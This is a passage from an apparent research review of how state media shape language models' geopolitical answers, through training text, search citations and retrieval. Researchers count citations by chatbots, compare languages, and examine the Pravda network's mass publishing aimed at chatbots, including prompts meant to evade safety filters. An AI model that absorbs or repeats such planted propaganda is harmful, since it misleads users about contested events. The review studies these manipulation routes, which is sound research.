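Most of these audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the cross-country study on models available when the paper came out in 2026. The main results held, and every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the relative favourability of local-language answers tended to be higher where press freedom was lower, with a correlation of −0.89, which is very strong for data of this kind.

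The newer models also completed many more of the state-coordinated phrases. But they completed more of the general web phrases too, and larger models memorise more of everything, so this does not show that developers are using more state media. DeepSeek V4 Pro was an extreme case, strongly favourable to China in both languages. Some of its English answers used official terms such as "whole-process people's democracy", the Chinese government's name for its own system.

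These replications show that the findings aren't limited to obsolete models. They repeat the same comparisons, though, so the objection that the evidence from commercial models is indirect still applies.

### What follows for English

If Chinese text moves answers towards Beijing, English text may move them towards Washington, but the gap between Chinese and English answers cannot show whether it does. Suppose that, on a scale of favourability towards China from −100 to 100, the Chinese answer was 20 points higher than the English one. A fair answer could still be anywhere on the scale. State media would be responsible for the whole gap if the fair answer matched the English one, and English-language hostility would be responsible if it matched the Chinese one.

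Asking in a third language does not solve the problem. A Spanish answer also reflects a mix of sources, and if it is close to the English one, that may only mean that Spanish and English newspapers share a view, or that the model applies what it learned from English text when answering in Spanish. Waight and colleagues treat English as a reasonable stand-in for how a model would answer without Chinese state-coordinated media, which suits their question but does not make the English answer neutral.

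Their data allow a rough test of whether English text favours Washington. If it did so in the way that Chinese text favours Beijing, answers about American and British leaders and institutions should be more flattering in English than in Chinese. The researchers found no clear preference either way. The results of the 37-country study are consistent with this. In countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as the English ones or somewhat less so, perhaps because competing newspapers publish a lot of criticism of their own governments. The study does not test English as a local language because too many countries share it, but the American and British press are hardly less critical.

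Waight and colleagues' conditions for strong influence also suggest that the effect is weaker in English, because no single government can fill English text with one set of phrases the way Beijing can fill Chinese text.

These results count against a crude version of the Western-sources view, in which English text makes models praise Western governments. They are much weaker evidence about framing, because a model can learn the Western press's criticism of its own governments and still treat those governments' position on Russia as the neutral starting point. Questions about whether a leader is good or an institution is corrupt would not detect this. Researchers would have to ask about disputes between countries and examine the wording of the answers.

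No published experiment appears to have directly varied the Western news in a model's training text and compared the resulting answers, though the method for doing so exists. Researchers could further pretrain two copies of one open model on English reports of the same events, one on American and British newspapers and the other on newspapers from, say, India, South Africa and Singapore. They could then ask both copies to describe Crimea, sanctions or the war in Gaza. Because later training text has extra influence on a model, a better but more expensive version would train two small models from scratch, one of them without the Western newspapers. The choice of comparison group would still be open to dispute, since many newspapers outside the West print stories from Western agencies.

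### Political stances in English training text

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about English text comes from comparing the views in open training collections with the answers of models trained on them. Ceron and colleagues did this for eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare, environmental protection and an "open" foreign policy. For each issue, they had a language model label sampled documents as supporting (S) or opposing (O) the policy, and calculated (S − O)/(S + O) from the counts. A score of 1 means that every document with a view supports the policy. They then measured three families of models on the same issues by asking each model about 239 statements from European voting guides, 2,160 times per statement in varied wording.

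The models' stances closely matched those in the text, with an average correlation of 0.88. Olmo 3 leaned in the same directions after pretraining as after post-training, and its correlation with its data rose only from about 0.92 to between 0.93 and 0.96. This fits the idea that a model learns its leanings mainly from pretraining text, at least on domestic policy. The post-training data leaned more strongly in the same direction. They contained fewer political documents, but left-leaning example answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

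The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. It rests on eight data points per model, and for Pythia, one of the three model families, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The stances in the training collections also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's views would match a collection it was not trained on nearly as well as its own. To show that the text makes the difference, researchers would need collections whose stances differ, and models whose stances differ in the same way. Ceron and colleagues say that their result does not establish causation, and they call for experiments that modify the training data.

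Ceron and colleagues describe a similar 2025 study on a narrower subject, in which Xu and colleagues searched training collections for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases on issues such as abortion and voting rights. They also found a strong correlation between the documents' stances and the models'.

None of this measures a Western point of view, and the balance between left and right is a poor proxy for one. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared topics such as relations with China and the workings of the US federal government.

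## Which outlets search-augmented assistants cite

In large counts of citations, Western news agencies and newspapers supply much of the news that search-augmented assistants cite, and English Wikipedia is often the most cited site. But when researchers asked about wars and territorial disputes, many of the answers cited sources close to the governments of Qatar, Turkey, China or Russia. Both results can be true of the same assistant, partly because they measure different things.

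### How a page becomes a citation

Companies publish few details of how their assistants search, and products differ. In outline, a citation comes about in five steps:

1. The assistant turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. It sends them to a search index, which is a stored and sorted copy of web pages.
3. The index returns a ranked list.
4. The assistant opens the pages that it can and may open.
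5. It writes an answer and attaches some of the pages as citations.

The language of a query has a very large effect on which sites are cited. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) put 500 English questions and their Chinese translations to Google from Milan. Google showed an AI overview, a machine-written summary above the ordinary results, for about 97 percent of the questions in each language. The overviews cited 5,341 sites in total, of which only 179 (3 percent) appeared in both languages. Counting the English and Chinese Wikipedias as different sites exaggerates the gap a little. Most of the questions concerned general knowledge, not news.

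Assistants also cite English-language pages when users ask questions in other languages. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions in six languages, all drawn from same-day BBC News reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). English Wikipedia was the most cited site overall. For Hindi questions, it was cited more than any Hindi-language outlet. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together supplied 5.4 percent of citations, against 2.2 percent for RBC, the leading Russian-language outlet. The researchers could not see the search queries, so the switch to English may happen when the assistant rewrites the question or when the index ranks the results. Using BBC stories also probably favoured English sources, because the English-language press is likely to have covered the same events.

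Assistants use different search indexes. According to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), Claude uses Brave, Gemini uses Google's own index, and OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google for ChatGPT but now says less about it. Because indexes rank outlets differently, one assistant may cite an outlet often and another almost never. An index can also favour its owner's sites. In Chinese overviews from Baidu, China's largest search engine, one site received 27 percent of all references, and Baidu's own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service were among the most cited sites.

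Search engines rank pages higher if they match the words of the query, are recent and have links from other sites. Publishers can tailor their pages to these criteria, and efforts to appear in AI answers are now called generative engine optimisation. Matching the query's wording matters most when few reputable outlets use those words. A search for news of the "special military operation", Moscow's name for its invasion of Ukraine, will tend to find pages that use that term.

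However, an outlet can be cited without ranking high in search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 29.8 percent of the domains cited in Google's overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. One likely reason is that Google sometimes runs several related searches for a single overview. The cited domains were on average more credible than those on the first page, so citing domains from beyond that page does not seem to lower quality in general.

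### Blocked pages and the BBC

Many Western newspapers are ruled out as sources when an assistant tries to open their pages. Paywalls stop some assistants, and publishers can also tell AI companies not to fetch their pages in response to users' questions. Publishers can do this without opting out of training crawls, and vice versa. FDD cites a study by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, which found that 71 percent of major news sites block this kind of retrieval. Al Jazeera has no paywall and does not block the main search bots.

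Access can strongly affect which outlets an assistant cites. Every question in the test by Suzgun and colleagues came from a BBC article, so the BBC was the obvious source to cite. Grok cited it in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok's higher rate may reflect looser compliance with such restrictions rather than better search. Claude still answered 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, presumably using other sites that carried the same facts.

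The BBC's reporting may reach Claude's answers through newspapers or websites that repeated it, even though Claude's citations alone give the impression that it ignores the BBC, one of the West's most prominent news organisations. State-coordinated text reaches training collections through copies in the same way.

### Which outlets get the most citations

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) is the first large count. It covers 24,069 conversations from a website where people put a question to two AI search models and pick the better answer. The answers, from March to May 2025, came from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They contained 366,087 citations, of which 32,865 (9 percent) went to news outlets. The table shows each company's most cited outlets as a share of its news citations. The "Western" column adds up the Western-based sites in each top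 twenty.

| Company | Most cited news sites | Top 20 sites' share | Western sites in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reuters 22.8%, Associated Press 12.2%, *Financial Times* 7.0% | 67% | 65% |
| Google | indiatimes.com 4.3%, *Forbes* 2.5%, Al Jazeera 2.5% | 32% | 19% |
| Perplexity | BBC 3.2%, Yahoo 2.7%, 163.com 2.0%, Sohu 2.0% | 29% | 21% |

OpenAI's news citations were overwhelmingly Western and came from very few publishers. Google's and Perplexity's were more varied. Four of the twenty news sites that Google's models cited most were Indian, and both companies' models often cited Chinese portals such as 163.com and Sina. Private companies run these portals but republish a lot of official news, so counting citations by web address probably understates how often the models cite Chinese state text.

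Licensing deals may explain part of OpenAI's pattern. By early 2025 the company had announced agreements with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time*, *The Atlantic*, *Le Monde* and Prisa, the Spanish owner of *El País* and the sports paper *AS*. Together their sites supplied 37 percent of OpenAI's news citations in Yang's data. Of these sites, only the Associated Press's also appears in the top twenty for Google or Perplexity. This is a correlation, and OpenAI may have signed deals with the outlets it already considered most useful. But FDD's statement that the leading AI companies do not pay for access is too sweeping, and the deals could plausibly lead an assistant to favour Western news without anyone intending a political effect. Suzgun and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found the BBC missing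 from ChatGPT's answers about UK news. They attribute this to licensing, not the quality of the BBC's journalism.

Yang's figures are weaker evidence about geopolitics than their size suggests, because most of the questions concerned technology, sport and similar subjects. That is why TechRadar and Healthline rank so high. The mix of outlets also depends on who was asking, since users in India will get more Indian sources. Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai, whose study Yang describes, examined geopolitics more directly by asking Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 election in five languages. Copilot relied heavily on British and American sources in all five.

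### Popularity, ownership and the state

Western outlets might be cited most simply because they are read most. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) tested how closely citations follow readership, using traffic estimates and citation counts for thousands of news sites. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use. The index is the sum of the squares of each outlet's percentage share, so a market split equally between two outlets scores 5,000 and one split equally among ten scores 1,000.

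In the typical country, citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five systems in the main data. The ratio ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini, with Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's overviews in between. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources. But the most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems' rankings of outlets also had a typical correlation of 0.65 with one another, far above the roughly 0.26 that their shared link with traffic would produce. Something other than popularity evidently leads them to the same outlets, possibly shared search indexes or publishers' decisions about which systems can access their content.

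In the main data, which came from English questions, the systems did not favour state-controlled media. In the typical country, these outlets' share of citations was 0.50 to 0.99 times their share of traffic, depending on the system. Editorially independent public broadcasters had lower ratios in every system, from 0.01 to 0.69. The two groups cover different countries and the estimates are rough, but this pattern would be expected if independent public broadcasters block AI companies more often than state-controlled ones do. It supports a modest version of the state-media view, in which state outlets gain relative to public broadcasters but are not cited more than their readership would predict.

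Assistants cited state-controlled media more often when people asked in a country's own language. Using the same public conversations as Yang, Carragher and Carley found that 16.7 percent of citations to a country's own outlets went to state-controlled media when the question was in the national language, compared with 6.0 percent when it was in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media.

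This resembles the result for training text, where answers in the languages of countries with a controlled press were friendlier to those countries' governments. Retrieval may therefore reinforce what the model has already learned, but the evidence is thin. It rests on 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and the over-citation of state media was not statistically significant when Carragher and Carley compared citations with traffic country by country. They also describe statistical claims from this dataset as hard to defend.

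### The FDD audit: Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan

FDD favours a hard line against Iran, Russia and China. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. About a third of the questions were neutral ("What happened in Crimea in 2014?") and the rest favoured one side ("How did Crimea reunify with Russia in 2014?"). Every question ended with "Cite your sources." The researchers used the ordinary chat windows, with new accounts and a new conversation for each question, and judged every cited source by hand.

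They report state-aligned sources in 57 percent of responses. What this means depends on the list of sources, which has 64 entries:

| FDD's country label | Sources counted as state-aligned |
|---|---|
| China | Xinhua, *China Daily* (three editions), CGTN, CCTV Plus, *Global Times*, *People's Daily*, *South China Morning Post*, *Beijing Post*, *Qiushi*, China.org.cn, China Taiwan Online and military news sites; also ministries, embassies, consulates, the constitution and a white paper |
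| Russia | TASS, Sputnik, Interfax, Pravda and a research centre; also the Kremlin and the foreign ministry |
| Turkey | Anadolu Agency, TRT World, *Daily Sabah*, *Yeni Safak*, A News |
| Saudi Arabia | Al Arabiya, *Arab News*, *Al Majalla* |
| Qatar | Al Jazeera |
| Egypt | *Al-Ahram*, *Egypt Today* |
| Iran or Lebanon | Press TV, Al Mayadeen |
| Palestinian or linked to Hamas | WAFA, PNGO Portal, *The Palestine Chronicle* |
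| Others | Channel News Asia (Singapore), *Kuwait Times*, *This Day* (Nigeria), InfoBRICS |

About 20 of the 64 entries are government websites or documents, not media. Citing them is often appropriate. One of the neutral questions asks for Russia's stated justifications for invading Ukraine, and the Kremlin's website is the best source for those. But an answer that quotes a Chinese white paper to explain Beijing's position on Taiwan still counts as a state-aligned response.

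The list has no outlet belonging to the American, Ukrainian, Israeli or Taiwanese governments. Yet Congress.gov, the website of the US legislature, was the second most cited source overall, behind Wikipedia and ahead of Al Jazeera. If the report had counted American government pages as it counted Chinese ones, its main finding would have looked rather different. The audit therefore cannot compare the assistants' use of Western and non-Western official sources, although Congress.gov mostly publishes bills and records and so is not equivalent to the Chinese pages.

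Al Jazeera also dominates the result. FDD says the assistants cited it for 52 percent of questions, and for 70 percent of the neutral ones about Gaza. If the 52 percent is measured the same way as the 57 percent of questions that drew any state-aligned source, only about 5 percent drew such a source without also drawing Al Jazeera. Al Jazeera's place on the list is disputed. The executive summary refers to propaganda aligned with the interests of America's adversaries, but Qatar is a security partner of the United States, and Turkey is a NATO ally. The figures for outlets from the main US rivals are lower. *China Daily* appeared for 20 percent of Taiwan questions, and Pravda and TASS for 20 percent of the neutral ones about Ukraine.

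FDD uses "Pravda" to mean a network of websites that pass off Russian state news as independent local reporting. Its list gives no web address for Pravda, and several unrelated outlets share the name, including the independent *Ukrainska Pravda*. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the researchers distinguished the network from these outlets.

The unit behind FDD's percentages is also unclear. The appendix prints 171 questions, which makes about 513 answers from three assistants. FDD counted 228 citations of Al Jazeera, too few for 52 percent of those answers to cite it. The 52 percent must therefore be the share of questions for which at least one assistant cited Al Jazeera. If FDD calculated the 57 percent in the same way, the share of individual answers with a state-aligned source could be anywhere from 19 to 57 percent, depending on how often the assistants cited such sources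 on the same questions.

In a smaller test in the same report, FDD sent the questions through the companies' interfaces for software developers instead of the chat windows. The share of neutral Gaza questions on which the assistants cited Al Jazeera fell from 70 to 45 percent, and citations of Anadolu Agency fell from 14 to 2. FDD could not explain the gap. Automated audits that use these interfaces may therefore find fewer state-aligned sources than ordinary users see.

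### Russian sources and the EU's sanctions

In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik in its member states. Search engines, including Google, came under pressure to restrict such outlets in their results. In principle, such restrictions should keep these outlets out of the search results an assistant retrieves for a user in the EU.

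For *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas and his colleagues (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages, collecting 300 answers. They connected through Spain, France, Germany and Italy for the languages of those countries. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 18 percent of the answers. Many of these sources were under EU sanctions, but the category was broader and included official pages, such as the foreign ministry's, and sites with links to Russian intelligence.

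The wording of the question mattered more than its language. Russian state sources appeared in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent for questions with a pro-Russian slant, and 24 percent for questions that demanded material to support a pro-Russian claim. The share varied less by language, from 9 answers in 60 for French and German to 12 in 60 for Spanish and Italian. This is consistent with the much larger language effect for Russian and Mandarin, because the Russian state does not dominate the news in any of ISD's five languages.

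Almost a quarter of answers about Ukraine's military conscription cited a Russian state source, while answers about Ukrainian refugees were the least likely to cite one. ISD suggests that some topics have "data voids", where a search finds few results from reputable sites and propaganda fills the gap. Among the chatbots, ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and Gemini the fewest. Gemini also declined to answer some of the slanted questions, so its low count may be due as much to refusals as to better choice of sources.

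A ban that works by web address can miss articles reposted on other sites. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited the same English RT article each time, from an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it. It is also unclear how the EU sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet, and Maristany de las Casas asks the European Commission to clarify this. The ban does not directly apply outside the EU, and Suzgun and colleagues found RT's Arabic site among the sources that GPT-4o-mini used for Arabic questions. However, RT is missing from FDD's list, which suggests that the three assistants did not cite it under its own name in English.

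ISD found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers, collected at about the same time as FDD's. The two audits used different questions and partly different chatbots, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to treat either rate as typical.

### Is the search engine to blame?

In July 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared how often six chatbots and four search engines link to state-aligned sites. With NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, NPR's reporters wrote 30 English questions about false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, put them to each chatbot and search engine, and checked the linked sites against several databases of state media. State-aligned sites appeared at largely similar rates in the AI answers and the search results, which suggests that chatbots cite them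 because of what is on the web and how search indexes rank it.

FDD's examples suggest the opposite. Claude cited Pravda on one question about casualties in Ukraine, and ChatGPT cited Al Mayadeen, which FDD describes as a mouthpiece of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, on three others. Neither site appeared in the first hundred Google results for the same questions. But FDD chose these cases because they were surprising, and Claude does not rely on Google alone. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, neither does ChatGPT. NPR's comparison is the better guide to the general pattern, at least for false stories, where state-aligned sites produce an unusually large share of the coverage.

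Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found that 90 percent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because the figure combines these three kinds of failure, it does not show how often the choice of sources was at fault. It also does not show which outlets the chatbots cited.

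### Share of citations and share of answers

Yang mostly measures an outlet's share of all citations, as do Carragher and Carley. FDD and ISD measure the share of answers that contain at least one citation of a certain kind. The share of answers is nearly always larger, and it grows with the number of citations per answer.

A hypothetical assistant gives 100 answers about a war, with ten citations each. Of the 1,000 citations, 700 go to Western outlets, 80 (8 percent) to state-aligned ones, and 220 to Wikipedia, aid agencies and other sites. If the state-aligned citations are spread at random, the chance that an answer contains none of them is 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 0.43. About 57 of the 100 answers therefore cite at least one state-aligned outlet, the same percentage as FDD's, even though Western outlets have almost nine times as many citations and appear in practically every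 answer.

If a share p of citations is state-aligned, the chance that an answer with n citations includes at least one state-aligned citation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The next table applies this formula to other cases.

| Citations per answer | State-aligned share 3% | State-aligned share 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 8% |
| 4 | 11% | 28% |
| 10 | 26% | 57% |
| 17 | 40% | 76% |

These lengths are realistic. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave 1.3 links per answer and Gemini 3 Flash gave 4.0, while Google's English overviews in the study by Li, Guan and colleagues showed about 17 sites each. An assistant that cites more sources will look worse in an audit that counts answers with at least one state-aligned citation, even if its choice of outlets is the same. Pooling several assistants' citations for each question also raises the count. If three assistants each give ten citations,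 a state-aligned share of just under 3 percent is enough for 57 percent of questions to draw at least one.

Real citations tend to cluster. Two of DeepSeek's answers in the ISD audit cited four Russian state sources each. If the 80 state-aligned citations in the example came in groups of four, they would appear in only 20 answers. The assistant would then look better in an audit that counts affected answers than it would in the random case, even though almost half the sources in those 20 answers would be state-aligned.

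Both measures are valid. A person who clicks on a single link cares about the share of citations, while someone worried that a state outlet will gain credibility by appearing next to Reuters may care more about the share of answers. But it is a mistake to compare one study's share of answers with another's share of citations and conclude that assistants have moved from Western to state sources.

There is still no count of both for the same geopolitical questions. Western outlets probably supply most of the news citations in answers to such questions, at least in English, but the evidence comes mainly from questions on other subjects. In the multilingual test by Suzgun and colleagues, which did use current news, Al Jazeera's English site and Anadolu Agency were among the ten most cited domains. Researchers could calculate the Western share of citations for Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan from FDD's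 public data, without asking the assistants any new questions.

### NewsGuard's labels

In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced that its reliability ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses, though only for people who install its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month after a free trial. The extension displays a score next to each site the chatbot cites. TASS, for example, gets 15 out of 100 and a warning to proceed with "maximum caution". The announcement does not mention any agreement with OpenAI or Google.

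The labels do not affect which outlets the assistants cite, because the extension adds them in the user's browser after the assistant has chosen its sources and written its answer. They may help subscribers decide which links to trust, but everyone else sees the same citations without scores. If OpenAI or Google used the ratings to rank or exclude sites, one American company's judgments of reliability would directly affect which countries' news appears in the answers.

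## Whether the retrieved sources change the answer

Controlled experiments show that retrieved articles can change a model's answer, sometimes by a lot, although an assistant can also cite an outlet without adopting its account. Retrieved articles have had less effect on live assistants' answers, at least when researchers asked about stories that fact-checkers had already shown to be false.

### Who owns a disputed territory

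The most direct evidence comes from a test that Bryan Li, the lead author of the state-media audit, has run in three versions with different colleagues. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) took 251 disputed territories from tables in an English Wikipedia article and asked models which claimant each one belongs to. It asked each question in several languages, such as Russian, Ukrainian and English for Crimea, which made 720 queries in all. The source tables name a controlling country for 161 of the territories.

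The test produces three scores:

- Factuality is how often the model's English answer agrees with Wikipedia.
- Consistency is how often the model gives the same answer in different languages. If it gives Crimea to Ukraine in English and Ukrainian but to Russia in Russian, only one of the three pairs of languages agrees.
- Geopolitical bias compares the model's agreement with Wikipedia in the controlling country's language and in the other claimants' languages. If the rates were 90 and 45 percent (invented figures), the first would be twice the second and the score would be 100 percent.

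The second version, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), gave the models Wikipedia articles before they answered. The answers were most consistent when the articles were in several languages, while using articles in a single language increased the bias.

Unlike state media, Wikipedia's language editions share a policy of neutrality. In the third version, Li and colleagues therefore replaced Wikipedia with the state-media articles from their 2026 audit. They converted each article and question into a list of numbers and gave the model the articles whose numbers were closest to the question's. They varied whether the articles were in English, and so aimed mainly at foreigners, or in the country's own languages. They also varied whether the articles came only from the country associated with the question's language or from all the claimants.

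Giving the models articles from one country's media shifted their answers towards that country's claims, and its English-language articles had the largest effect. With these articles, the bias score passed 100 percent for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, meaning that their answers matched Wikipedia's more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in its rivals' languages. The average territory has only 2.3 claimants, so an answer that differs from Wikipedia's will usually name the rival.

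Li and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the English articles had a stronger effect. Governments may argue more forcefully when they write for foreigners, or models may adopt a point of view more readily from English text. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The second would matter more for the Western-sources view, because it would apply to the BBC's English articles as well as RT's.

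In the large citation counts, assistants often cited English pages when answering questions in other languages, so it is plausible for an assistant to be asked a question in Russian and read Russian state media in English.

Every model's answers were more consistent across languages and less biased when it read the claimants' pooled media than when it read one country's media alone. The answers were not more factual, however, and the pooled articles led to the largest drops in agreement with Wikipedia. A model that reads both sides may name the same claimant in every language, even if Wikipedia names a different one.

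Compared with no retrieval, retrieving state media articles lowered factuality in 8 of 16 combinations of model and setting, left it about the same in 6 and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8 combinations. This comparison favours Wikipedia because answers were scored against Wikipedia, so a model that copied from a retrieved article would score well even if the article were wrong.

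The experiment is strong evidence that retrieved articles can change a model's position, because the researchers changed the articles and kept the question the same. It is weaker evidence about today's assistants, because all four models date from 2024 and the researchers leave tests of newer ones to later work. They also gave the models only state media, whereas a live assistant would usually find Wikipedia and several newspapers too. The results better indicate what happens when one government's outlets dominate the search results.

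The results also don't show whether Western outlets have the same effect. The collection includes independent public broadcasters, but the scores are averages across all the countries. Someone would have to check, for example, whether the BBC's articles move answers about the Falkland Islands towards Britain as much as Russian outlets move answers about Crimea towards Russia.

### False stories put to live assistants

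In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a test using false stories that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. In one, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine for Russia's June shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. The researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Every chatbot they asked rejected the premise, as did Google's AI overview.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR used a narrower definition of failure. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often. A search engine could pass with one accurate link even if the user clicked on a different one, which makes the chatbots' lead more impressive.

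Machine-written summaries above the search results debunked most of the false stories, but less often than the chatbots did, and they left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries mostly debunked the stories, Microsoft Bing's mostly did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

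The chatbots did better even though they linked to state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines did. This is the best evidence that an assistant can cite an outlet without accepting its account. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition for the Taiwanese president's resignation, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

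The companies dispute parts of the test. A Google spokesperson told NPR that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. Google also said it had updated some of the answers, and Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. Asking the same questions again would therefore probably give better results, but this would not be evidence of general improvement.

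The test has a larger limitation for studying Western framing. All the false stories came from China, Iran or Russia, and all the questions were in English, so it cannot show whether assistants would challenge false claims by the US or Ukrainian government as readily. Rejecting a false story also doesn't show how an assistant frames the war, since it can deny that Ukraine bombed a monastery while describing the rest of the war in either side's terms.

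An assistant's ability to debunk these stories may also depend on the sources it finds. NewsGuard had already fact-checked the stories, and other organisations had probably fact-checked some of them, so an assistant that found a fact-check could repeat its conclusion. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said the assistant had found the debunking and summarised it for him. If accurate reports help an assistant, their absence should make it more vulnerable to false stories. An argument about Russia's Pravda network centres on this possibility.

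### The Pravda network

The network has about 150 websites that present Russian state news as local reporting. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites seem to have few human readers. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

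Some researchers concluded that the network's articles are meant mainly for machines to read. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, called this tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated them in 33 percent of answers, which seemed to show that the tactic worked.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 English questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern on 22 April 2025, with four separate runs of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site.

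The two percentages measure different things. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, that it relied on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and that it counted some answers even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. The choice of prompts could matter a great deal. *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024) describes three kinds of prompt in NewsGuard's earlier audit, one of which came from a "malign actor" openly trying to produce disinformation. An answer to such a prompt shows whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, but not what an ordinary reader would see.

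The lower figure has weaknesses too. It comes from only thirteen questions, and three of them were easy because major news outlets had already debunked the claims. The researchers call their study preliminary. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called the claims false. This is only anecdotal support for the lower figure, and the chatbots may have improved since NewsGuard's test.

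#### Flooding or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, the gaps in reputable coverage that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also suspected in its audit. If the network had succeeded in grooming the chatbots, they argue, its sites should turn up in answers to many kinds of question. They appeared only for narrow ones:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
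|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Well-known false claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The pattern fits the explanation, but it partly results from the study's design. The researchers wrote the last group of questions to match stories that only Pravda sites carried, so a search that found anything closely relevant was likely to find Pravda.

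A network that floods the web with millions of articles will inevitably be the only source on some subjects, and its owners may be satisfied with that. According to Lawfare, false stories can exploit these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, once fringe sites have repeated them often enough. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could aim at such gaps, but doubt that the Pravda network does, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but it matters less to a user who asks about an obscure claim and finds only Pravda's version.

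The two sides are also partly arguing about different stages, because "grooming" covers both training and search. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates the data that chatbots retrieve, while the Alliance for Securing Democracy says that the network's articles enter the training data. Counting links to Pravda sites gives evidence only about search, because a model that learned a false story in training could repeat it without citing a source.

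#### Citing Pravda and believing it

In the Harvard study, Copilot gave almost all of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site. Roughly three in ten of its 104 answers cited the network, compared with almost none from the other chatbots. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, which amounted to 13.5 percent of its answers.

Copilot cited Pravda most often, but Gemini repeated the most false claims, so a count of Pravda citations would have largely missed Gemini. Only 4 of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 may have drawn on training text, on other websites with the same story, or on no source at all.

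Citing a Pravda site can help the network even when the answer rejects the site's claim. Of the 30 answers that cited a site without supporting its claim, only one explicitly identified that site as a source of disinformation. About two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation campaigns. The remaining third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes an invented story look like an open dispute without stating anything false. Some of these answers would probably have passed NPR's strictest measure, because they do challenge the story a little.

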